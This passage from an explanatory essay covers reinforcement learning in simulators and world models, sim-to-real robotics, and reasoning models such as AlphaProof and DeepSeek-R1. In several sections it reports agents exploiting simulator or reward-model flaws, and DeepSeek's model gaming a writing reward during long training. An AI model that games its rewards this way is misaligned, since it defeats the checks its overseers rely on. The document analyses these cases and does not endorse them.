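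Training in a generated world also requires a goal and a way to tell whether the agent has reached it. XLand's simulator can check exactly whether two objects are touching, but Genie 4 outputs only pictures and sound. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始* (2026) reports that a Gemini model can divide a goal into steps and assess from the pictures whether each step has succeeded. If those assessments became the reward, an agent could be rewarded for steps that Gemini wrongly marked as successful, as well as for real successes.

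Google DeepMind lists agent training among Genie 4's future applications, citing its game-playing agent SIMA as an example, but reports no results from such training. In a robotics demonstration, a Gemini model writes a plan and Genie 4 depicts a robot carrying it out. This is evidence that Genie 4 can depict the task, but not that a robot has learned it.

Published figures for how long these worlds last differ, partly because they measure different things. Parker-Holder and Fruchter said that Genie 3 stayed consistent for a few minutes, but TechSpot, citing a Google talk, reported around one minute. For Genie 4, Google DeepMind gives "a few minutes" of continuous interaction. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports consistent scenes for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Mynavi News, writing after Genie 4 opened to subscribers in November, gives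 about one minute of continuous control, compared with up to three for Genie 3. All are far shorter than AdA's half-hour episodes.

Errors within those few minutes may be a bigger problem. Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several edits or as the user moves around, and that interactions between several agents remain hard to model. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) describes people in Genie 3 who seemed to walk backwards, and argues that simulated worlds with unreliable physics can't be trusted to train agents for the real world.

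An agent would treat these errors as facts about its world. Suppose it has to find a key, and objects sometimes appear when the camera turns away and back. Spinning could then earn more reward than searching the drawers. If objects also vanished when out of sight, the agent would have less reason to remember where it had left them. Drift would also interfere with AdA's kind of learning. When two objects disappear after touching, AdA can conclude that they were the wrong pair, because XLand's rules stay fixed throughout a task. In a drifting world, the disappearance might be an error unrelated to the task's rules.

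Hand-written simulators also contain errors, such as the one that let seekers ride boxes. But Baker and colleagues could trace that behavior to a particular movement rule, which a programmer could change. Genie's errors come from a trained network and can vary between scenes, so they are harder to find and correct before an agent learns to exploit them.

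## Do skills learned in simulation work in the physical world?

Even a hand-written simulator with no programming errors is a simplified copy of the physical world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the mismatch between the two environments the reality gap. They distinguish it from the performance gap, which is how much one policy's results change when it moves from the simulator to the robot:

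performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

The performance gap is the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in the physical world. *MATE* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot fetched and placed a bottle in nine of ten simulated trials and seven of ten physical ones. Measured in success rates, the gap is 20 percentage points, though with so few trials much of it could be chance. A policy that works under many conditions may still perform well on a robot that its simulator describes badly, so a large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap.

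### Where simulators go wrong

Contact is one of the hardest things to simulate. When a real finger presses on an object, the materials deform, friction changes with speed, and the surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators use simple approximations of these effects to run quickly, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip on the robot. Real sensors add noise and delay, so the robot acts on measurements that are slightly wrong and out of date. Its motors also lose strength when the battery voltage drops, and its joints wear.

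Reinforcement learning can make these errors more harmful because an agent may learn to exploit them, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they rode boxes. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that if a real robot runs a policy that exploits simulator errors, it can endanger itself and people nearby.

More accurate physics would not solve every problem. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as correctly inserted because it has reached the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. A robot may also encounter objects that were not in its training.

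### Measuring, varying and adapting

Engineers can correct the simulator using measurements of the real system, vary the simulator's settings at random, or adapt the policy using data from the real robot. They often combine these methods.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) sent the same commands to a real robot hand and a simulated one. The fingers moved differently, so the researchers added tendons and pulleys to the simulation and adjusted its settings until the movements matched more closely. Adapting a policy on a real robot is harder, because the robot can fall and someone has to set it up again. *Robot Trains Robot* describes a robot arm that supports a practising humanoid robot, detects its failures and resets it automatically.

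Random variation, usually called domain randomisation, is less intuitive because it deliberately makes most simulated worlds differ from the real one. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used it in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target. At the start of each simulated episode, their program drew new values for 95 settings, including the puck's friction and the mass of each part of the arm. The policy did not receive these values, but it had a memory of its earlier observations and actions.

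An example shows why memory helps. Suppose the puck has to travel one metre on a table that is either smooth, with a friction coefficient of 0.2, or rough, with a coefficient of 0.4. A puck that leaves the arm at speed v slides v²/(2fg) metres, where f is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 m/s².

1. The policy pushes the puck at 2 m/s. On the smooth table it would slide about one metre and reach the target. It stops after half a metre, so the table must be rough.
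2. The remaining half metre requires a push of 1.4 m/s on a smooth table but 2 m/s on a rough one.
3. A policy that remembers the first push can choose 2 m/s. A policy without memory sees only a puck at rest half a metre from the target, which looks the same on both tables. If it chooses 1.4 m/s, the puck stops 25 cm short.

Training on varied friction therefore favours a policy that uses its memory, just as training on hidden rules led AdA to test combinations of objects. On a real table, the policy can estimate friction in the same way, as long as the true value is within or near the range it practised on. Nobody has to program this or decide which properties the policy should estimate.

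Peng and colleagues found that their robot arm performed about as well on the real task as in simulation. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) reports that policies with memory transferred consistently to Cassie, a two-legged robot, when their training had included random variation, but not otherwise.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI automated the choice of how much to vary the simulation. Training began in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand. Periodically, the program set one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy performed well and narrowed it if not. By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the cube from 49 to 66 mm.

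The researchers first tested the method on an easier task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions. The table gives the average number of successes before the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached the maximum of 50.

| Random variation in training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
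| Automatic ranges, longer and larger training run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies had similar scores in simulation, but one did about five times better on the real hand. A high score in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that a skill will transfer. Transfer can also be fragile. A policy that averaged 18.8 successes in OpenAI's earlier work averaged only 4.0 when the researchers reran it after changing the hardware and the simulation.

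The Rubik's Cube task was a fixed sequence of 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as difficult as solving it. In ten trials, the best policy completed at least half the sequence six times and the whole sequence twice. It read the angles of the faces from sensors inside the cube. When it had to get the angles from cameras instead, it reached the halfway point twice and never finished.

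An existing program, the Kociemba solver, calculated the moves needed to solve the cube, so the policy only had to learn to carry them out with the hand's fingers. A separate network estimated the cube's position from three cameras, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. Even with this help, the policy needed about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the policy was inferring the actual conditions. In simulation, its first flip took about 5.6 seconds, but with practice its time fell to about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a joint, it failed more often at first and then adapted, though not completely.

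They then trained probes to read the cube's properties from the policy's memory. After a few seconds of handling, a probe could correctly classify the cube as larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time. For mass, accuracy was only 50–60%, little better than guessing. The policy for the plain block, which tossed the block to turn it, stored more about mass. The memory apparently stores the properties that affect success at the task rather than a general physical description of the object.

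### The Swift racing drone

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, adjusted their simulator using measurements from real flight instead of varying it randomly. Their drone, Swift, raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. Its policy, a small network without memory, trained in simulation for 50 minutes. The researchers then flew the drone for about 50 seconds, recorded how its movements and position estimates differed from those in the simulator, added these errors to the simulator, and trained the policy further.

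Besides those 50 seconds of real data, the researchers had already used recorded flights to fit the simulator's model of air resistance, and flight logs to model how battery voltage affects the motors. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, a policy trained with random variation but without such data could not complete a lap.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races.

| Opponent | Swift's wins | Races |
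|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 5 | 9 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 4 | 7 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 6 | 9 |

Swift also had the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time. Of its ten losses, four followed collisions with the opponent, four followed collisions with a gate, and two happened because it was slower. Swift could not detect its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. It reacted faster than people, with a delay of 40 milliseconds compared with about 220 for expert pilots, but its camera supplied a quarter as many frames per second as theirs.

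The human pilots coped better with changes than Swift did. They could continue after a crash if the drone still worked, whereas Swift had not trained for this. Swift's vision system also relied on the track looking as it had during training. According to NEDO, a Japanese research agency, the system could not cope when the room's lighting was too strong. According to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, the robotics researcher Guido de Croon thinks that wind, less clearly defined gates and other drones would also pose sizeable challenges.

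### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Some recent robots have coped with more varied conditions. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Robotics*, August 2026) describes a 1.2-metre robot trained entirely in simulation to find a ball and kick it into a goal. The simulation varied the ball's mass, friction and bounce, and imitated the real camera's errors and missed detections.

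The real robot succeeded in about 80–90% of attempts from positions near the goal and 60–70% from farther back, close to its success rates in simulation. It made ten attempts from each position. The robot also played on grass, soil, asphalt and rubber without further training. The team that used the controller won two international competitions in 2025, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11.

The policy used one second of past observations to estimate the ball's true position, reducing the typical error just before a kick from 34 to 19 cm. Unlike the Rubik's Cube policy, it was explicitly trained to recover such hidden information. Without that part of its training, its estimates were no better than the raw camera measurements. The policy received no information about other players and did not learn to pass or dribble. Its training rewarded movements that resembled recorded human motion, so it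 did not learn to move entirely from scratch.

*Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also built on human movements. A Unitree G1 robot used its depth sensor to choose between stepping over, vaulting and climbing obstacles, including one 1.25 metres high, nearly its own height. Grasping is less reliable. Techno-Science's *This robot learned in 150,000 virtual worlds before acting for real* describes FetchMan, a method that combined imitation and reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 simulated scenes. With no further training, a real G1 walked to a single object and grasped it in 73.3% of trials.

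A robot's athletic performance is a poor guide to its practical ability. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that a robot at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, then crashed into a padded barrier. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) notes that robots at the event struggled with tasks such as hammering nails.

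### Who supplied the physics?

The skills learned in simulation transferred largely because people had written roughly correct physics into the simulators. Swift's simulator contained equations for lift, drag, gravity and the response of the motors. The simulated Rubik's Cube had 26 pieces connected by 66 joints, in a physics engine that calculated the forces between them. The agents learned to act in worlds that obeyed these equations, which is different from discovering them.

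Inferring the actual conditions is also a more limited achievement. In the puck example, the policy works out which of two friction coefficients applies, but people supplied the law relating friction to distance and decided that friction can vary. Similarly, a policy could learn to distinguish strong from weak gravity without learning that gravity weakens with distance, since gravity was the same everywhere in the simulated world.

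The Rubik's Cube hand could still turn the cube when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied some of its fingers together, conditions that its training had not included. But they did not measure how often it succeeded, and the glove mainly changed friction and shape, which the simulator had also varied. If the simulator's law of friction had been badly wrong, varying the friction coefficient might not have helped, and the agent would have needed real experience to find the error.

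### Learning the model from real experience

*DayDreamer* (2022) avoided hand-written physics by running the Dreamer algorithm on four physical robots without a simulator. Each robot learned its own world model from real experience. A four-legged robot learned to stand up and walk in about an hour, and a wheeled robot learned to reach a target using only camera images. All four robots used the same algorithm and settings, but, like DreamerV3 in Minecraft, each started without a previously learned world model or skills.

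*V-JEPA 2* (2025) comes closer to reusing a model. It first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the latent states of missing parts of each video. Its designers then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of a robot's actions. According to *World Models*, the resulting system could plan for real Franka robot arms without task-specific training or reward. The arms picked up and moved objects in new environments, but people had to supply the intermediate goals.

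V-JEPA 2 used only a small amount of robot data, which is encouraging because video is much easier to collect than robot experience. But it learned from recordings rather than its own trial and error, so it supports learned world models more than the idea that an agent could discover everything for itself. Its successful planning also doesn't show that it has found physical laws, as the experiments on planetary orbits illustrate.

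### Testing robots inside video models

Researchers also use learned video models to test robot policies. The policy receives a generated image and chooses an action, the video model generates what happens next, and another AI model judges whether the robot succeeded. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between these results and results on real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 test sessions. The second test was easier in one respect, because the video model received the actions each policy had already chosen and only had to predict their results.

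A model's predicted success rates can correlate highly with the real ones and still be wrong. If three policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and a model predicts 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation is a perfect 1. Such a model could help researchers choose the best policy but would mislead them about whether that policy was ready to use.

Video models tend to be too optimistic. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models sometimes showed a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. Its own model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the error was measured against results from a conventional simulator, not a physical robot.

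A world model can get even the ranking of policies wrong. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real order of two robot policies when less computation was used to generate each image. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model may also misjudge a policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits the model's errors. The risk is greater if the policy trains inside the model, because it is then rewarded for successes the model wrongly predicts.

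## How much of today's progress depends on starting from human data?

Video models learn about the world from recordings, many of them made by people. The most capable AI agents of 2026 also start from human data, mostly text, then improve through reinforcement learning, and they can do far more than any agent trained from scratch. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

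Little is public about how Claude learned to do this. Anthropic's 2025 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, lists public web pages, work by paid contractors and text generated by Anthropic among the training data, but the mixture is proprietary. The proof therefore doesn't support the strong version of the argument, in which an agent learns everything from its own experience. It may support the weak version, in which the agent starts from human data but improves mainly through experience. Systems with published training methods provide better evidence of what each stage of training contributes.

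### AlphaProof

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaProof treats Lean as an environment. The state is the list of facts established so far and goals still to prove. An action is a short command, called a tactic, that attempts the next step. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so shorter proofs have a higher total reward.

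If a tactic splits the problem into separate goals, only the longest branch counts towards the return. Suppose one split leaves goals that need 2 and 8 more steps, and another leaves two goals that need 5 each. Both require 10 steps in total, but the returns are −8 and −5, so AlphaProof learns to prefer the balanced split.

Training had three stages:

1. A network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
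2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. It tried to prove or disprove about 80 million formal problems, using a tree search like AlphaZero's, and learned from the results that Lean confirmed. A model based on Google's Gemini had produced these problems from about a million written in ordinary language. Even a bad translation was useful, because it was still a valid problem.

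After the third stage, the agent solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (excluding geometry) with only 300 search simulations. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each problem, which raised its success rate to 58.3% using an average of 500 chip-days per problem.

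At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved, and took two to three days on each. It and a separate geometry program together scored 28 points out of 42, one point below a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean, and a Gemini model suggested possible answers for AlphaProof to test.

Hubert and colleagues call the first stage an essential foundation, and a comparison with Go suggests why. When two random players finish a game of Go, one of them wins, so a learner gets some information from its first game. But random text almost never forms a valid Lean tactic, let alone a proof. An agent starting from random weights would be in the same position as MuZero in Montezuma's Revenge, where it never found a reward to learn from.

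### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much a language model could improve without human examples of reasoning. The researchers gave a pretrained model questions with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct answers in the required format, but not for any particular way of reasoning. Training raised the share of problems it solved on a single attempt at AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, also wrote longer solutions, checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

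For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared them with one another. The score that determined whether an answer became more or less likely was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose correct answers receive 1 and wrong ones 0, ignoring the reward for format. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Correct answers score about +1.73 and become more likely, while wrong ones score −0.58 and become less likely. If all 16 are wrong, there is no difference between them to learn from. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, but for a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts the chance is only 0.16%.

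The method therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds occasionally. DeepSeek's base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), these included a lot of mathematics and code, and thus many examples of reasoning. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The paper explains that training on this data let the base model generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero means that the later stage of training used no human examples, whereas AlphaGo Zero used none at any stage.

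The longer solutions are also weaker evidence of better reasoning than they seem. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified a bias in DeepSeek's learning method that can make incorrect answers progressively longer.

DeepSeek then trained a more usable model, R1. Training began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, and later stages added other data and rewards based on human preferences.

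| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preferences) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The extra training made R1 much better at following instructions and giving answers people like, but it did little for mathematics and science overall. Several things changed at once, so the table can't show how much of the effect came from the human examples.

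### New abilities or sharper ones?

R1-Zero's higher scores could mean that it had gained new abilities or that it used existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out which by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

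Suppose a base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 80% of the time but never solves B. Its average success rate on one attempt, pass@1, has risen from 3% to 40%. But in 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B. The base model's pass@256 is therefore about 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

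Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models solved more when given many. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The base model also assigned high probabilities to solutions written by the trained model, which suggests that it could already have produced them.

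Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 hard problems it had answered correctly and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. Answers to programming problems had to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by chance.

By contrast, a small model could solve a wider range of problems after distillation, which means training on solutions written by a stronger model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar comparison by DeepSeek. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained directly by large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. R1 had acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning, so the distilled model's advantage can't be credited to human data alone.

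Other researchers read the evidence differently. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which supplied some of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, had called the gains "a genuine enhancement" rather than just a reranking of answers. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new chains of reasoning by improving the simple skills that make them up. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem only about once in a million attempts, even though it can already do every step. If training on easier problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time.

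Both sides accept that a model can't learn from problems it never solves, and they mostly disagree about how far training can go. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal proof that methods of this kind make no progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard training has this limit, but argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

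The latest work still finds that much of the reasoning ability is already in the base model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) attributes the gain from RL to "a few decisions the base model would not make". It cites earlier findings that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. In another study it cites, starting the answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain for one family of models.

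Sharpening seems the better description for the models that Yue and colleagues tested, but their test cannot show that reinforcement learning never adds abilities. With unlimited attempts, a player choosing random moves would eventually reproduce a brilliant game of Go, but that would not mean AlphaGo Zero had learned nothing new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that their base models produced correct answers within realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. AlphaProof's gains are harder to describe as sharpening, because its earlier versions did not catch up even with more search. Yue and colleagues also suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

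### Language models that practise on games

If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a pretrained model can already do, training it on even a simple game might improve its reasoning on other tasks. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model that processes images and text on arcade-style games such as Snake. The model improved on visual mathematics problems and on questions from many academic subjects, although the games contained no equations or worked solutions.

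In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) had a language model play two-player games against itself. They first reported that training on Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, improved its results by 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% in general reasoning. The same model improved less when they trained it to imitate 25,000 expert games than when it learned through self-play.

Kuhn poker has only three cards and cannot teach algebra, so training on it more plausibly reinforced habits that the model had already picked up from text, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. An agent that learned the game from random weights would have no mathematics for these habits to improve. The results support using games to train a pretrained model, but they provide little evidence about what games can teach a model from scratch.

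### SIMA 2

Game training can also make a model worse at other things. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional video games using screen images, a keyboard and a mouse. The agent began as a small Gemini model and learned first from game data, mostly recordings of human players, and then by reinforcement learning. Afterwards, its scores were 8.4% lower than the original model's in programming, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower in science. Unlike the models that played Snake and poker, SIMA 2 spent much of its training imitating keyboard and mouse actions.

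Knowledge from text and images was not enough to play the games, however. Without game training, the small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%.

The SIMA Team tested the agent on two games excluded from its game training. In Minecraft, it completed at least one task in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, did so in two. Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft, so ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, is a better test. In ASKA, SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus, and its success rate was more than ten percentage points above SIMA 1's. The tasks were hard for people too. On a selection of them, first attempts by players new to the games succeeded about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft.

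SIMA 2 then learned from its own play in the game ASKA. One Gemini model could propose tasks, and another scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. The same model supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that model scores highly rather than from playing better. A separate test, in which people gave the retrained agent instructions, is more convincing because the agent got much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

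The same method worked in worlds generated by Genie 3. After practising in urban scenes, SIMA 2 improved on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, again according to Gemini's scores. The tasks mainly involved finding and reaching things. The SIMA Team calls this a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside a general world model.

AdA, which learned from scratch, also adapted to new tasks, but only within the kind of world it had trained in. SIMA 2 could recognise a campfire in a game it had never played because Gemini had already learned what campfires look like. SIMA 2 also relied on human data for the tasks and the judge that allowed it to keep learning.

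### Language models as training environments

A language model can also serve as the environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents models trained on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict, in text, how a computer will respond to an agent's action. They can simulate systems such as a command line, a search engine or a phone app.

The Qwen Team trained a web-search agent without access to the real web. A simulator generated consistent fictional worlds, such as one in which 430 people have moved to Mars. Because the facts were fictional, the agent could not answer from memory and had to search. Training raised its score on a real web-search benchmark from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the period compared.

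Training on the simulated search engine worked better partly because its designers left complete answers out of the result summaries, so the agent learned to open the pages. The agent trained on the live engine opened fewer pages as training went on, because real summaries often contained enough information. A simulation can teach a useful skill without copying the world exactly, provided that its designers know which skill to encourage.

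Such instructions were crucial when agents practised using software tools. The score on one benchmark fell from 32.4 to 31.5 without them and rose to 36.1 with them. The researchers based the instructions on other AI agents' successful attempts in real software, including details of what the environment contained.

The Qwen Team also trained an agent directly to predict how computers respond. Without further training, the agent got better at acting, gaining 9 to 11 points on three benchmarks outside the areas it had trained on. Algorithms related to MuZero similarly benefited from learning to predict what would happen next. But the Qwen agent had already learned a great deal about computers from text, so this result doesn't show that learning to predict would be enough for an agent that started with no knowledge.

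### Does human data limit what an agent can find?

Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI without human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Sutton argue that an agent that imitates human thought may inherit its mistakes. An agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might have explained them by Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond these ideas by testing them against the world. Silver's best evidence is that AlphaGo Zero beat a version of AlphaGo that had learned from human games.

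Some research on language models supports his view of imitation. Guo and colleagues argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that human examples cap a model's performance and discourage it from finding better, less human ways to reason. They add that written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts a learner needs. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that conventional training on example answers before reinforcement learning may hold back advanced reasoning.

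But these are objections to copying human solutions, which R1-Zero avoided even though it started from human text. Its reward depended on whether an answer was right, not on how a person would have reached it. AlphaProof first imitated human proofs, then went well beyond them. Mathematicians had failed for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so learning from human writing evidently doesn't confine a system to what people already know. It could still steer the system towards familiar kinds of ideas, and an agent without human data might find others.

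Silver and Sutton's example from the history of science can also support the case for starting from human data. The people who replaced old theories had usually studied them first, and Newton built on Kepler's laws. Human knowledge gave them a starting point for useful experiments, much as pretraining gives a model some correct answers to learn from.

Go also has a clear result that a program can check, which many human activities lack. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had no reliable way to check the quality of writing automatically. For such tasks, they relied on human-made examples and kept reinforcement learning short, because longer training led the model to exploit flaws in the reward. An agent that learned only from experience would need some other source of reliable feedback.

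## How much can success in games show about intelligence?

A program can check who won a game of Go, but the result doesn't show how much practice the winner needed, how well it copes with unusual opponents, or whether it would still play well if the game changed slightly. Researchers have tested all three, and their findings are the main reason to treat a high score as weak evidence of general ability.

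### Skill and the practice behind it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it is at a task. His definition accounts for the range of tasks, how much generalisation they demand, the knowledge the system started with and the experience it needed. Suppose two agents each reach 10,000 points in a game that is new to both, one after an hour and the other after a thousand hours. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. Its hour would be less impressive if its designers had given it a map of the level. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for practice before the test, so a designer could raise an agent's score by training it for longer.

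Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on 20 billion frames of each Atari game. At 60 frames a second, that is 10.6 years of continuous play per game, or about 600 years for all 57 games. MuZero Reanalyze used the equivalent of 39 days per game.

Later agents need much less practice than MuZero. EfficientZero trains on two hours of play per game, roughly a fifty-thousandth as much. But it starts from random weights in each game, so learning one game doesn't help it learn the next.

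People bring knowledge to a game that an agent starting from random weights lacks. Someone who sees a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge already knows what ladders are for, so comparing hours of practice alone is unfair to the agent. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for prior knowledge, but nobody has a good way to measure how much of it a person has. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also casts doubt on the definition itself, accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubting that the everyday notion reduces to it. A physicist who learns slowly and then makes a great discovery would be hard to fit under the definition.

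### Beating a superhuman Go program

An agent that has practised enough to beat every human player can still have large gaps in its skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to defeat KataGo, a leading Go program, at settings that make it superhuman. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

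The result also undermines Elo ratings, the usual measure of skill at Go. A player who wins 97% of games should be rated about 600 points above the opponent (400 × log₁₀(0.97/0.03) ≈ 604), so ratings computed from these games alone would place a poor player far above a superhuman one. Elo puts every player on a single scale, which works only if a player who beats a strong opponent can also beat the people that opponent beats.

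The attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness was not unique to one network. The attack was also simple enough for human experts to learn and then use to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help.

KataGo searches with the real rules of Go, as AlphaZero does, so its blunders must come from how it evaluates positions or chooses which moves to examine, not from a faulty model of the rules. That would fit what Hamrick and colleagues found in MuZero, whose value network became unreliable in situations reached only through unlikely actions. A program that learns from games against itself rarely encounters strategies that neither side would normally choose.

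An obvious defence is to train KataGo on the adversary's games as well. Wang and colleagues attacked versions trained this way and found that the core vulnerability remained. KataGo had apparently learned from the extra games to counter particular attacks, but not to recognise the underlying danger.

KataGo is still a good player. A win rate averages over the opponents a program happens to meet, and an adversary is about the worst opponent it could meet. The average may be what matters for a Go program, but a general problem solver would face situations that nobody had selected to suit its training, so its worst cases matter too.

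### Easier versions of Atari games

Atari agents can fail without any adversary. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games, because each original comes in a single version, which researchers can't use to test whether an agent has learned anything more general. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) compared agents with people on such variations, mainly ones that make a game simpler. Agents with different learning algorithms and network designs performed far worse on these simpler versions, while people did not.

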